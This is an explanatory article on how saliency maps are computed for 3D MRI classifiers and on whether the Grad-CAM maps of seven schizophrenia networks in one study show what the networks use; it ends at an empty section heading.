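# Do saliency maps show what a 3D MRI classifier uses to diagnose schizophrenia?

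## How saliency maps are computed from a brain scan, and what it means for a network to use a feature

A saliency map is an image that scores each point of a brain scan by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. Researchers also call it an attribution map or a heatmap, since they usually print it as a layer of colour over the scan. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map from a trained network and a scan. More than a dozen methods are in use, and they can produce quite different maps for the same network and scan.

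Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia from symptoms and history, and no scan can yet confirm or rule it out. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, describe its anatomical changes as subtle and distributed. Neural networks can still distinguish patients' scans from those of healthy volunteers (the controls) with accuracy well above chance, but they output only a number, without an explanation. Jelitzki and colleagues wanted saliency maps to check that a network relies on brain tissue and not on the border of the image, and to find brain regions that may be involved in the illness. These two purposes require different evidence, and much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from treating them as one.

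### From a scan to a score

An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field, and a computer turns these signals into a three-dimensional image. In a T1-weighted scan, the usual choice for studying anatomy, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker, and the fluid in and around the brain is nearly black. The network's input is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

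Jelitzki and colleagues prepared their scans in a fairly typical way. They removed the skull from each image, aligned every brain to a standard template so that a given position corresponds to roughly the same anatomy in everyone, rescaled the brightness to run from −1 to 1, and reduced the resolution to 2 mm. Each person's scan was then a cube nominally 128 mm wide, with 64 voxels along each side and 262,144 brightness values in total.

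The classifiers are 3D convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small cube of weights, say 3 × 3 × 3. The network slides the filter through the scan, and at each position it multiplies the 27 voxels underneath by the 27 weights and adds up the products. The sums form a 3D grid called a feature map, with large values wherever the local pattern of brightness resembles the pattern of weights. A function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling then keeps one value, often the largest, from each 2 × 2 × 2 group of cells, which halves the grid along every side. The next layer applies its filters to these smaller feature maps. Osadebey, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting deep learning models for glioma survival classification*, built a small network of this kind to predict how long patients with brain tumours would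 survive. It had three blocks of convolution, ReLU and pooling, with 6, 16 and 32 filters.

The last layers combine the final feature maps into an output score. Training adjusts all the weights, over many passes through scans with known diagnoses, until the score is high for patients and low for controls. The schizophrenia networks of Jelitzki and colleagues each have a single output, so one number covers both groups. This score is a mathematical function *S*(*x*), where *x* is the whole scan, with 262,144 inputs. Anyone who has the weights can compute *S* exactly, but it is difficult to condense its behaviour into one picture the size of the scan.

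### What a gradient measures

The oldest answer for image networks, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013, is to take the slope of the score with respect to each voxel:

$$G_v = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_v$ is the brightness of voxel *v*, and $G_v$ is the rate at which the score would rise if that voxel alone became very slightly brighter. A negative $G_v$ means the score would fall. The backward calculation used to train the network gives $G_v$ for all 262,144 voxels in one pass, so the map takes very little computation. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, which drops the sign of $G_v$.

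Suppose a toy model with two voxels computes *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂. Its gradient is (3, −2) for every scan. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) point out in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that the gradient map of a linear model does not depend on the input. The map describes the model and contains no information about the particular patient.

Multiplying each slope by the voxel's own brightness brings the patient back in:

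$$I_v = x_v \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_v}$$

For a scan with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, "input times gradient" gives the toy model's two voxels the values 3 and −2, which add up to the score of 1. In a linear model, the method therefore divides the score into contributions. In a deep network, the values may not add up to the score. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) describes another problem, which is that the brightness of the input can dominate the map regardless of its importance. On scans rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a voxel in the exact middle of the brightness range has the value 0, so its value in the map is always 0, however steeply the output depends on it.

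Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look like static. Munroe and colleagues trace this to "shattered gradients": neighbouring or nearly identical inputs can have very different slopes, because the function is full of small kinks. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the kinks away. It makes *N* copies of the scan, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the mean of the gradients:

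$$\bar{G}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_v}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The symbol $\varepsilon_n$ stands for the noise in copy *n*, drawn independently for each voxel from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Rahman and colleagues set σ to 1 in their 2023 formula. That much noise would hide most of the anatomy in a scan whose brightness runs from −1 to 1, so in practice the researcher has to choose σ. In their 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues warn that the map is sensitive to σ and to the number of copies, and that averaging can blur features that really are sharp.

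All three formulas rest on slopes, and a slope can be zero at a point where the input matters a great deal. Take a function of a single input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

This equals *x* when *x* is below 1 and stays at 1 for all higher values. At *x* = 2 the output is 1, and it would be 0 if *x* were 0, so the output depends on *x* even though the slope at *x* = 2 is zero. Munroe and colleagues call this the saturation problem. The table gives the score that *x* would receive from several procedures. One of them, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a chosen baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the distance between them.

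| Procedure at *x* = 2 | Score for *x* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | the function is flat there |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 2 × 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | practically 0 | the noisy copies stay on the flat part |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | about 0.16 | 16% of copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | the slope is 1 along half of the path |
| Replacing *x* with 0 | 1 | the output falls from 1 to 0 |

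Suppose a network's score rises with the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, but levels off once they are clearly enlarged. For a patient with very large ventricles, the gradient map could be blank at the ventricles even though their size raised the score.

So a gradient measures local sensitivity, which is different from use. A counterfactual definition fits the example better, in which a network uses a feature of a scan if its score would have been different had the feature been different in some stated way. The change must be stated because the answer depends on it. Changing *x* from 2 to 1.5 has no effect, but changing it from 2 to 0 eliminates the output. For a brain scan, the change might be to black out a region, or to replace it with the average of many healthy brains or the same region from another person, and a network can respond differently to each.

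### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes its slopes at a late layer of the network instead of at the voxels. Selvaraju and colleagues published it in 2017 for ordinary photographs. Osadebey and colleagues and Jelitzki and colleagues extended it to three dimensions, which mostly means adding a third index to the sums. Let $A^k$ be the *k*-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, and $A^k_{ijl}$ its value in the cell at position (*i*, *j*, *l*). The method first gives each feature map one weight, the average slope of the score over all *Z* cells of that map:

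$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ijl}}$$

It then adds the feature maps together in proportion to their weights and sets whatever is negative to zero:

$$M_{ijl} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ijl}\Big)$$

The last step enlarges the grid *M* to the size of the scan by interpolation.

Suppose a late layer has two feature maps, each with four cells in a row. The first map has values 0, 2, 4, 0 and weight 0.5. The second has values 3, 0, 1, 0 and weight −1, meaning that its pattern lowers the score. The weighted sum is −3, 1, 1, 0. Setting negative values to zero gives the map 0, 1, 1, 0, which omits the evidence for "control" in the first cell, even though that value was the largest in magnitude. To get a map for the control side of a network with a single output, one usually reverses the sign of the slopes, which Jelitzki and colleagues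 call a "counterfactual explanation". The sum becomes 3, −1, −1, 0 and the map 3, 0, 0, 0. The two maps come from the same scan and network but highlight different cells, and each leaves out the evidence shown in the other.

The averaging step can lose more than that. For example, a network might score asymmetry by taking the value of one feature map in a left-hand cell and subtracting its value in a right-hand cell, giving, say, *S* = 5 − 3 = 2. The slopes are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so Grad-CAM returns an empty map even though the output depends entirely on those two cells. This can happen in networks that keep the positions separate, but not in networks that average each final feature map over the whole brain before scoring, because there the slope is the same in every cell.

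Pooling also lowers the resolution, with each round halving the number of grid cells per side. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scan with 128 voxels per side in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*. After four rounds of pooling, 8 cells per side remain, and each represents 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres if the voxels measure 1 mm per side.

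A smaller scan gives an even coarser map. A scan with 64 voxels per side at 2 mm is 128 mm across. If the network again halves the grid four times, four cells remain per side, 64 in all, each 32 mm wide with a volume of about 33 cubic centimetres. The human cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick, so a single cell can cover several folds of cortex, the white matter beneath them and part of a deeper structure, all of which receive the same value. Interpolation smooths the edges between cells and makes the result look like a cloud with a definite centre. Bhati and colleagues stress that it cannot restore detail that the late layer has lost.

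Even the 32 mm figure slightly overstates Grad-CAM's precision. A cell's value also depends on voxels outside the cube it represents, because every filter takes in neighbouring values. In a network with four blocks, each a 3 × 3 × 3 filter followed by halving, the region that can influence one final cell is 46 voxels wide. At 2 mm per voxel, that is 92 mm, most of the width of the scan, but Grad-CAM colours only the central 32 mm.

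Choosing an earlier layer gives a finer grid. Munroe and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's classifier for which Grad-CAM produced more detailed maps on earlier layers, but those maps mostly highlighted edges and junctions in the image, because that is mostly what earlier layers respond to.

### Sharing the score backwards

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It distributes the network's output score backward, layer by layer, to the voxels, without making small changes to the input. Suppose a unit near the top has a score of 10 to pass on, and two units below it contributed 6 and 4 to its input. They receive scores of 6 and 4. Each then divides its score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit's contribution is its activity times the weight of the connection. The rule conserves the total, so the voxel scores should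 add up to the output score. In practice, researchers add a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by almost zero, and a little of the total is lost as a result.

The sharing rule is a convention, and LRP has several. Some treat positive and negative inputs separately, others favour the positive ones, and researchers often mix rules within one network. Munroe and colleagues note that LRP is sensitive to these settings and can be hard to tune. In a network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs and which has no constant terms, the basic rule gives exactly the same map as input times gradient, a result that Rahman and colleagues credit to Ancona and colleagues. LRP also does not solve the problem with the flat function above. At *x* = 2, the ReLU that links *x* to the output has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the output and LRP assigns no relevance to *x*.

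LRP returns a value for every voxel without enlarging a coarse grid, and its maps tend to look crisper than those of Grad-CAM. A detailed map can still be wrong about individual voxels, and Bhati and colleagues caution against treating crispness as spatial precision.

### Three questions that one picture cannot answer together

When a saliency map for a schizophrenia classifier highlights a region such as the right frontal lobe, people tend to draw one of three conclusions, each about a different thing.

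Which features a trained network uses depends on that particular network's weights. In principle, one could identify these features by changing scans and recording the network's score, without knowing anything about schizophrenia.

*Where in the scan does information about the diagnosis lie?* This question is about a population of scans. A region carries information if its contents would help someone guess who is a patient, whether or not a given network uses that information.

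What schizophrenia does to the brain is a question about biology and cause and effect. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia* (2026) lists enlarged ventricles, a thinner cortex and reduced grey matter among the structural findings.

A network may not use every region that an illness affects. Suppose the illness shrinks two regions, A and B, always by the same proportion. Both regions then carry the same information, so a network needs only one of them and may learn to use A. A map that perfectly showed what this network uses would highlight only A, and a researcher who took it for a map of the illness would wrongly conclude that B is healthy. If the network were trained again from different random starting weights, it might use B instead. The two maps would then disagree completely, even though both were correct. Munroe and colleagues cite evidence that identically trained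 networks with different random starts can yield markedly different maps. They also note that saliency methods tend to highlight a few of the features that distinguish a class and omit the rest.

An effect of the illness can also be real but nearly useless for classification. Suppose some measure of the brain is, on average, 0.2 standard deviations lower in patients than in healthy people. A study with thousands of participants would establish that difference beyond reasonable doubt, but the best possible classifier based on that measure alone would get only 54% of people right, against 50% for guessing. A network would gain little accuracy from using the measure, so its absence from a saliency map is almost no evidence that the illness doesn't affect it.

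A region can carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to the disease process. For instance, patients may move more in the scanner, which slightly blurs their images. A network that has memorised a small set of training scans can also use features that carry no information about the diagnosis of new people.

Every method described so far explains one score for one scan. To draw conclusions about patients in general, researchers average the maps of many people or test them statistically against the maps of controls. This can show what a network does consistently, but the result still describes the network rather than the illness, because each map only explains how the network scored a scan.

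### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map is *faithful* to the degree that it marks what the network's output depends on and nothing else. It is *plausible* to the degree that it matches what experts expect to see.

If a processing error made patients' scans slightly brighter in one corner, outside the head, a network trained on them could classify them very well by averaging the brightness of that corner and ignoring the brain. Its gradient map would mark the corner and be zero everywhere else. This map would be entirely faithful to the network, even though a neurologist would find it absurd. A fake attribution method that ignored this network and coloured the frontal and temporal lobes of every scan would produce a map that fits textbook accounts of schizophrenia but is not at all faithful, because the network's output does not depend on any voxel the map marks.

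The absurd map is useful because it would show that the network is faulty, but a researcher who judges maps by how plausible they look would discard it and keep the fake map.

Real cases are harder because nobody knows beforehand what the network depends on. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that without independent knowledge of the right answer, one cannot tell a wrong map from an accurate map of a network that has learned a shortcut. A strange-looking map may therefore result from a bad attribution method or a bad network. Plausible-looking maps are ambiguous too, though people worry about this less. A map that highlights the frontal lobe may mean that the network uses the frontal lobe, or that the method tends to highlight large structures like it whatever the network does.

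Siegel and colleagues also give an example in which the methods disagree about the same network and scans. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and applied it to patients with multiple sclerosis and to matched controls. According to LRP and a related method, the ventricles mattered more to the age estimate in the patients than in the controls. According to SmoothGrad and another method, they mattered less. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true, which is right if each map is supposed to show what the network uses. But a ranking by sensitivity and a ranking by share of the score can be opposite without an error in either calculation, and in that case the mistake is to caption both maps "regions important to the model". For example, a voxel with a slope of 0.1 and a value of 50 contributes 5 when one multiplies the two, while a voxel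 with a slope of 1 and a value of 2 contributes only 2, even though the score is more sensitive to the second voxel.

Schizophrenia researchers have usually judged saliency maps by whether they look plausible. In *Detecting schizophrenia with 3D structural brain MRI using deep learning*, for example, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied Grad-CAM to check that their network was responding to patterns relevant to the task. They used a rough brain mask to rule out meaningless regions, then asked whether the highest-scoring regions were physiologically meaningful. This check is sensible because it would catch a network that relied on the corner of the image, but it would miss a saliency method that produces plausible maps for any network.

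### What neuroimaging studies use, and how often they test it

Rahman and colleagues counted the methods used in more than 300 neuroimaging papers for their 2023 survey and found that Grad-CAM and related methods were the most common, followed by SHAP (which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players), integrated gradients and LRP. The plain gradient ranked eighth and SmoothGrad tenth, which was last. Bhati and colleagues reviewed a smaller and more recent set of 32 studies of three-dimensional medical images, published between January 2018 and May 2026, about half of them on MRI. Grad-CAM or a variant appeared in 21, LRP in five, and integrated gradients or conventional saliency in four. They attribute Grad-CAM's popularity to its fit with convolutional networks and the wide choice of ready-made software, neither of which is a reason to think that its maps are accurate.

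Researchers rarely test these maps. Munroe and colleagues reviewed 75 neuroimaging studies, including some with functional scans and some with explanations built into the network. Sixty-two did not assess robustness, meaning whether the explanation stays the same with different training data, different scan processing or another random start. Twenty-six did not check whether the explanations matched the biology, 31 checked only by eye or by comparison with earlier literature, and 18 made a quantitative comparison.

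Those 18 quantitative evaluations compared saliency maps with measures such as outlines of lesions, results pooled from earlier studies, scores on cognitive tests, and the change between two scans of a person who developed Alzheimer's disease in the meantime. These are good measures of what an illness does, but only indirect measures of what a network uses. A network may reach the right diagnosis without using the lesion, and a faithful map of that network would then score badly. Munroe and colleagues treat fidelity to the network as a separate property. The closest measure in their tally is selectivity, which is whether removing the highest-scoring regions changes the output most, and they list one study that measured it.

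Bhati and colleagues reached similar results in the later review. Only four of the 32 studies they examined measured the quality of their maps numerically. One scored the maps' overlap with known locations, and another checked whether each map's values added up to the network's score. The other two tested faithfulness by altering the highlighted voxels and recording how the output changed.

The way maps are displayed adds further uncertainty. Of the 30 studies in that review whose networks processed whole volumes, 29 showed the maps only as flat slices, which can leave out regions with high scores. Rahman and colleagues found no agreement on how to rescale a map before printing it or how to handle negative values. Both decisions affect how much of the brain is coloured, so a published map can look focused or diffuse for reasons unrelated to the network.

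## Seven schizophrenia classifiers trained on the same 192 brains

Jelitzki and colleagues are among the few researchers who have scored their saliency maps numerically. They scored maps from seven quite different networks trained on the same scans. The networks diagnosed schizophrenia about equally well, but their Grad-CAM maps looked very different. In their preprint's abstract, the researchers conclude that only two of the seven rely on plausible information about brain structure. They used those two to search for regions that the illness may affect.

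### The scans and the networks

The scans come from the MCIC collection. Four research sites scanned 158 patients and 169 controls for it between 2004 and 2006. One site's scans never became public, and ten other people's scans failed a file conversion because metadata was missing, which left 101 patients and 91 controls. The patients were 34 years old on average and the controls were 32. Men made up 77% of the patients and 67% of the controls, so labeling every man a patient and every woman a control would classify 56% of people correctly.

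Two of the networks, Sequence 1 and OhNet, were trained on these scans alone. Sequence 1 has three blocks of convolution, and OhNet is a copy of an earlier schizophrenia classifier. The other five were pretrained, which means that their filters came from training on a different task. Med3D10 was pretrained on a mixture of medical scans, and RiekeNet on MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. ResNet18 and Mixed Convolution came from *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (2017) and were pretrained to recognise human actions in video clips. When they process a brain scan, one axis of the brain takes the place of time.

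The seventh network, BrainID, was pretrained entirely on synthetic input images. To make them, Liu, Puonti and colleagues (*Brain-ID*, 2023) started from 2,045 labelled brain anatomies, filled each structure with random brightness values, and then deformed and degraded the images. They trained the network to reconstruct a clean T1-weighted scan of the same brain from these images, so that its features would depend on anatomy and not on the scanner's settings.

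Jelitzki and colleagues replaced the last layer of each of the five pretrained networks with two dense layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Retraining the older layers brought no benefit, so they left those layers unchanged. Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Pretraining had largely fixed what those feature maps respond to, and the schizophrenia scans mainly determined their weights. A filter that learned to detect the outline of a moving body will still respond to some outline in a brain scan, whatever the diagnosis. Some of the disagreement between the seven sets of maps may therefore come from the pretraining.

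They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 192 scans into five folds of 38 or 39, trained each network on four folds and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test. All seven networks averaged well above 70% correct. Their AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.85. AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks' accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.89).

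That comparison could only have detected large differences. If a network is right 75% of the time, its accuracy on 38 scans will vary by about 7 percentage points by chance, and each network had only five such values. The accuracies are also probably a little too high, because Jelitzki and colleagues report each network's best accuracy in each fold and adjusted some training settings on the same held-out scans. Still, no network was clearly better than the others, so they could not use accuracy to choose between the maps.

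### Three criteria for a plausible map

For each architecture, they used the network from its best fold to compute Grad-CAM maps for the scans held out from training. They excluded scans the network misclassified, because those maps might highlight regions that do not support the correct classification. They then applied three criteria.

The first is mass accuracy, the share of a map's total intensity that falls inside a chosen mask. If a map's values add up to 10 and the voxels inside the mask contribute 7, its mass accuracy is 70%. Jelitzki and colleagues used a mask of the whole brain, padded to allow for Grad-CAM's blur. They avoided a mask of regions already linked to schizophrenia because it would have favoured networks whose maps match the literature. They rejected a network if more than half of the intensity fell outside the brain, but were more lenient with the maps of controls.

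The other two criteria use the centre of mass, which is the average position of a map's intensity:

$$c = \frac{\sum_v M_v\, r_v}{\sum_v M_v}, \qquad d = \lVert c - c_0 \rVert$$

Here $M_v$ is the saliency of voxel *v*, $r_v$ is its position and $c_0$ is the centre of the image, so *d* is the distance between the centre of the map and the centre of the image. The second criterion is that *d* varies little from person to person, with a standard deviation at most a tenth of the image's width. The third is a clear difference in *d* between patients and controls. The table gives the averages in voxels, with standard deviations in brackets, and the input sizes that Jelitzki and colleagues list in the preprint's supplement.

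| Network | Input size | *d*, patients | *d*, controls | p-value for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 64 × 64 × 64 | 6.77 (2.94) | 28.43 (14.40) | 0.000002 | too much outside the brain |
| OhNet | 64 × 64 × 64 | 6.95 (3.38) | 7.21 (3.94) | 0.83 | too much outside the brain |
| Med3D10 | 128 × 128 × 128 | 17.55 (4.20) | 12.01 (9.09) | 0.03 | too much outside the brain |
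| RiekeNet | 192 × 220 × 192 | 29.00 (22.01) | 24.06 (30.03) | 0.60 | too much outside the brain |
| Mixed Convolution | 64 × 64 × 64 | 1.69 (0.59) | 2.08 (0.64) | 0.06 | groups too similar |
| BrainID | 128 × 128 × 128 | 7.69 (1.79) | 15.95 (3.31) | 0.000000000002 | selected |
| ResNet18 | 64 × 64 × 64 | 6.09 (2.30) | 13.03 (4.55) | 0.000002 | selected |

Four of the seven networks failed the first criterion, mass accuracy. The other three had maps concentrated on the brain, and all three passed the second criterion. Mixed Convolution failed the third because its maps had similar centres in both groups, though its p-value of 0.061 narrowly missed the usual limit of 0.05, and this left two networks. Failing the third criterion is no reason to think that Mixed Convolution ignores brain structure.

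The third criterion is also a poor measure of whether two sets of maps differ, because it compares distances and ignores directions. If the patients' maps centred on a point 10 voxels to the left of the middle and the controls' maps on a point 10 voxels to the right, *d* would be 10 in both groups and the network would fail the criterion.

The number of maps behind these tests is unclear. In this kind of test, the degrees of freedom (a count of the independent values available to the test) equal the number of maps minus two. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that more degrees of freedom make it easier to reach significance. The article's table lists 39 degrees of freedom for BrainID and RiekeNet, which implies 41 maps, but a fold contains only 38 or 39 scans, and the misclassified ones should have been left out. Neither the article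 nor the preprint's supplement explains the difference. A difference of a few maps would hardly change BrainID's p-value, but it is still unclear which scans were compared.

### What the criteria can detect

A map that gives every voxel the same value contains no information. Its mass accuracy equals the share of the image that the mask fills. Jelitzki and colleagues deleted empty slices from the scans, so the brain should reach close to the edges of the image. An ellipsoid that just touches all six sides of a box fills π/6 of it, or 52%, and the padding around the brain would raise this further. The uniform map would therefore probably pass the first criterion. It would certainly pass the second, since its centre is in the same place for everyone. It would fail only the third, which rewards a difference between the groups, so the criteria depend heavily on the third to exclude uninformative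 maps like this one. Jelitzki and colleagues knew that uniform maps have central centres of mass, and they also inspected the average maps by eye.

Jelitzki and colleagues write that some of the networks that failed base their decisions primarily on areas outside the brain. But they had removed the skull from every scan, and if that worked, everything outside the brain has the same value in every image. Sequence 1 and OhNet received the scans without further rescaling, so for them the background should be −1 in patients and controls alike, and a constant value cannot help a network tell the two groups apart.

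Grad-CAM can highlight the background anyway. Filters usually have a constant term, so they can produce a non-zero value in an empty area. Each cell in the last layer also takes in voxels far outside the cube it colours, so a cell beyond the brain's edge may be responding to the edge. Rescaling or imperfect skull removal could also leave some real information in the background. Med3D10 and RiekeNet received scans that had been rescaled by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the software calculated those figures separately for each person, the background value would depend on the size and brightness of that person's brain. The low mass accuracies are therefore worth investigating, but they may be caused by Grad-CAM rather than the networks.

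Jelitzki and colleagues accurately describe their measures as checks of plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) counts overlap between a map and a mask drawn from human knowledge as a standard measure of plausibility. It cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of these, 181 evaluated their methods quantitatively, and 68 of the 181 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The basic difficulty, according to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), is that prior knowledge is independent of the model one wants to explain. Here, the brain mask would be the same even if the networks had random weights.

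The preprint's abstract goes further and describes what the networks base their decisions on. That is a claim about faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, warns that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility. A network that relied on an image border should be rejected, but a map could show that reliance only if it were faithful.

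Jelitzki and colleagues do not report a test of faithfulness. They did not replace the learned weights with random ones to see whether the maps changed (a randomisation test), or remove highlighted voxels to see whether the score fell (a deletion test). They also did not try Grad-CAM on a target whose location they knew, a kind of test it has failed elsewhere. They write that there can be no ground truth because the anatomy of schizophrenia is uncertain. That is true of the illness, but Grad-CAM can still be tested on the same scans with a target whose location is known.

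The original evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful came from photographs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the plain alternatives. This correlation is still weak, and the networks and images were very different from those in the schizophrenia study.

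### From two networks to the right frontal lobe

After selecting BrainID and ResNet18, Jelitzki and colleagues moved from individual maps to comparing patients and controls as groups. This is a clear improvement in principle over *Detecting schizophrenia with 3D structural brain MRI using deep learning*, which averaged only the patients' maps. Such an average cannot show whether a bright region is specific to patients, because the region might be just as bright in controls.

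The researchers tested whether each voxel's saliency differed between the two groups. Because some of so many voxels would differ by chance, they corrected the results with threshold-free cluster enhancement, which gives more weight to a difference when neighbouring voxels share it. They ran 20,000 iterations, applied a second, stricter correction, and kept the largest connected cluster of voxels for each network. Then they took the 1% of voxels in each cluster with the highest test values and used the AAL atlas to find which named brain regions they were in.

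The top 1% of voxels for each network lay mainly in frontal regions, and more on the right side than the left. BrainID's voxels also included left superior and right temporal regions, and the frontal regions they covered most fully were on the left. ResNet18's voxels were all in the right hemisphere, in frontal and deeper regions including the insula and the putamen. Both networks' voxels included parts of the right superior and inferior frontal regions, but the two sets had no voxels in common.

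Jelitzki and colleagues then relaxed the comparison. They intersected the two complete clusters and took the top 1% of the voxels in the intersection. These again lay mostly in right frontal regions. Two regions appeared in all three analyses: the right superior frontal gyrus and the triangular part of the right inferior frontal gyrus. (A gyrus is a ridge of the folded cortex.)

The researchers had predicted at the outset that networks that detect physical signs of the illness would highlight plausible anatomy and eventually converge. The strict comparison did not support convergence. The relaxed comparison was almost certain to produce shared voxels, because two large clusters in the same brain usually overlap somewhere, and the top 1% of any overlap always contains some voxels.

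However, the strict result is weak evidence against convergence, because the maps are too coarse to compare single voxels. *Spatio-temporal Action Recognition* (2019), a survey of video networks, describes networks of ResNet18's type as halving two of the input's three axes in one step, then all three in each of three further steps. If the adapted version kept those steps, it would reduce a scan with 64 voxels per side to 128 cells (8 × 4 × 4), each representing 2,048 voxels. Jelitzki and colleagues enlarged the grid by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies a cell's value to every voxel in it. One per cent of the image is 2,621 voxels, which would be little more than one cell.

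At the nominal 2 mm per voxel, that cell measures 16 × 32 × 32 mm. The insula, the putamen and part of the inferior frontal gyrus are close enough that they could share one cell, so a list of several named regions may come from a single number in the network's last layer.

BrainID's grid is probably finer. Liu and colleagues built BrainID as a five-level network, and Jelitzki and colleagues used the half that shrinks the image. A five-level network normally halves the image four times, which gives cells of 4,096 voxels. BrainID's cluster contained 100,743 voxels, or about 25 such cells, so the top 1% of the cluster is about a quarter of one cell. All voxels within a cell start with the same saliency and so have the same test value. Any ranking among them must come from later processing. For both networks, the top 1% is a finer selection than the maps can support, so it's not surprising that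 the two selections didn't overlap.

The article reports the size of ResNet18's cluster as 342,354 voxels, but it describes the maps as 64 × 64 × 64, which is only 262,144 voxels in all. Jelitzki and colleagues may have resampled the maps to a finer grid before counting, as they must have done at some point to intersect maps from networks with different input sizes. That would explain the discrepancy, but neither the article nor the preprint's supplement mentions resampling, and without knowing the grid, readers can't tell how much of the brain the cluster covers.

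### One output and two formulas

Comparing patients with controls assumes that both groups' maps measure the same thing. There is reason to doubt this because each network has a single output.

Grad-CAM can map a separate score for each class when a network has separate outputs for "patient" and "control", but with one output, both maps have to come from the same score. Jelitzki and colleagues call their control maps counterfactual explanations and refer to the original Grad-CAM paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues make such maps by reversing the sign of the slopes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" shows the parts, such as the dog, whose removal would make the network more confident that the photograph shows a cat.

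Suppose that Jelitzki and colleagues followed this definition, using the ordinary formula for patients and the reversed one for controls. Let *R* be the weighted sum of feature maps before Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero:

$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k, \qquad M_{\text{patient}} = \max(0, R), \qquad M_{\text{control}} = \max(0, -R)$$

For example, the last layer might have two feature maps of three cells each for a given brain, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), with weights +1 and −1. The weighted sum *R* is then (2, −2, 0). The saliency map is (2, 0, 0) if the brain belongs to a patient and (0, 2, 0) if it belongs to a control. Changing only the label therefore gives the same brain in the same network two maps with no highlighted cell in common.

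If each group contains twenty copies of this brain, the two groups are identical, but the average patient map is (2, 0, 0) and the average control map is (0, 2, 0). Their difference is (2, −2, 0), and because the maps don't vary within either group, it would be overwhelmingly significant on any statistical test. The centres of mass also differ, with the patient map centred on the first cell and the control map on the second.

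The difference in this example is exactly *R*, and that is no coincidence. For any number *R*,

$$\max(0, R) - \max(0, -R) = R$$

If patients and controls had the same *R* in every cell, subtracting the control maps from the patient maps would return *R*. The test would then find every cell where *R* is reliably above or below zero, which is where the network's features consistently push everyone's score up or down. That would describe the network, but it wouldn't show where patients' brains differ from those of controls. A right frontal cluster could appear because the network's features there raise the score of every scan, including those of healthy people.

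Some of the results fit this reading. For Sequence 1, the average patient map is centred 7 voxels from the middle of the image. The average control map is centred 28 voxels from the middle, close to the sides of the cube, which are 32 voxels away. This difference would be less odd if features that raise the score lay in the brain and features that lower it lay near the border than if the network found its evidence in different places depending on who was in the scanner. Jelitzki and colleagues link the weaker control maps to the single output, which they think forces a network to memorise one set of features.

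The objection depends on what "counterfactual" means in their article. It applies only if they used two formulas instead of one for everyone, and it would then affect the third selection criterion as well as the voxel tests, because the distance *d* comes from the same maps.

Applying both formulas to every scan would settle the matter without retraining any classifier. If patients and controls still differ in the right frontal lobe when both groups have ordinary maps, the formula is not responsible. If the cluster disappears, but returns when the ordinary and reversed maps of the same people are compared, the formula produced it. One could also shuffle the diagnoses before computing the maps and run the rest of the analysis as before. Clusters as significant as the published ones would show that the procedure creates them.

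The 20,000 iterations of the cluster correction do not replace this control. In the usual version of that method, each iteration shuffles the labels of finished maps. If the two groups' maps come from different formulas, the difference between the formulas passes the correction as a real group difference.

### Selecting and testing on the same maps

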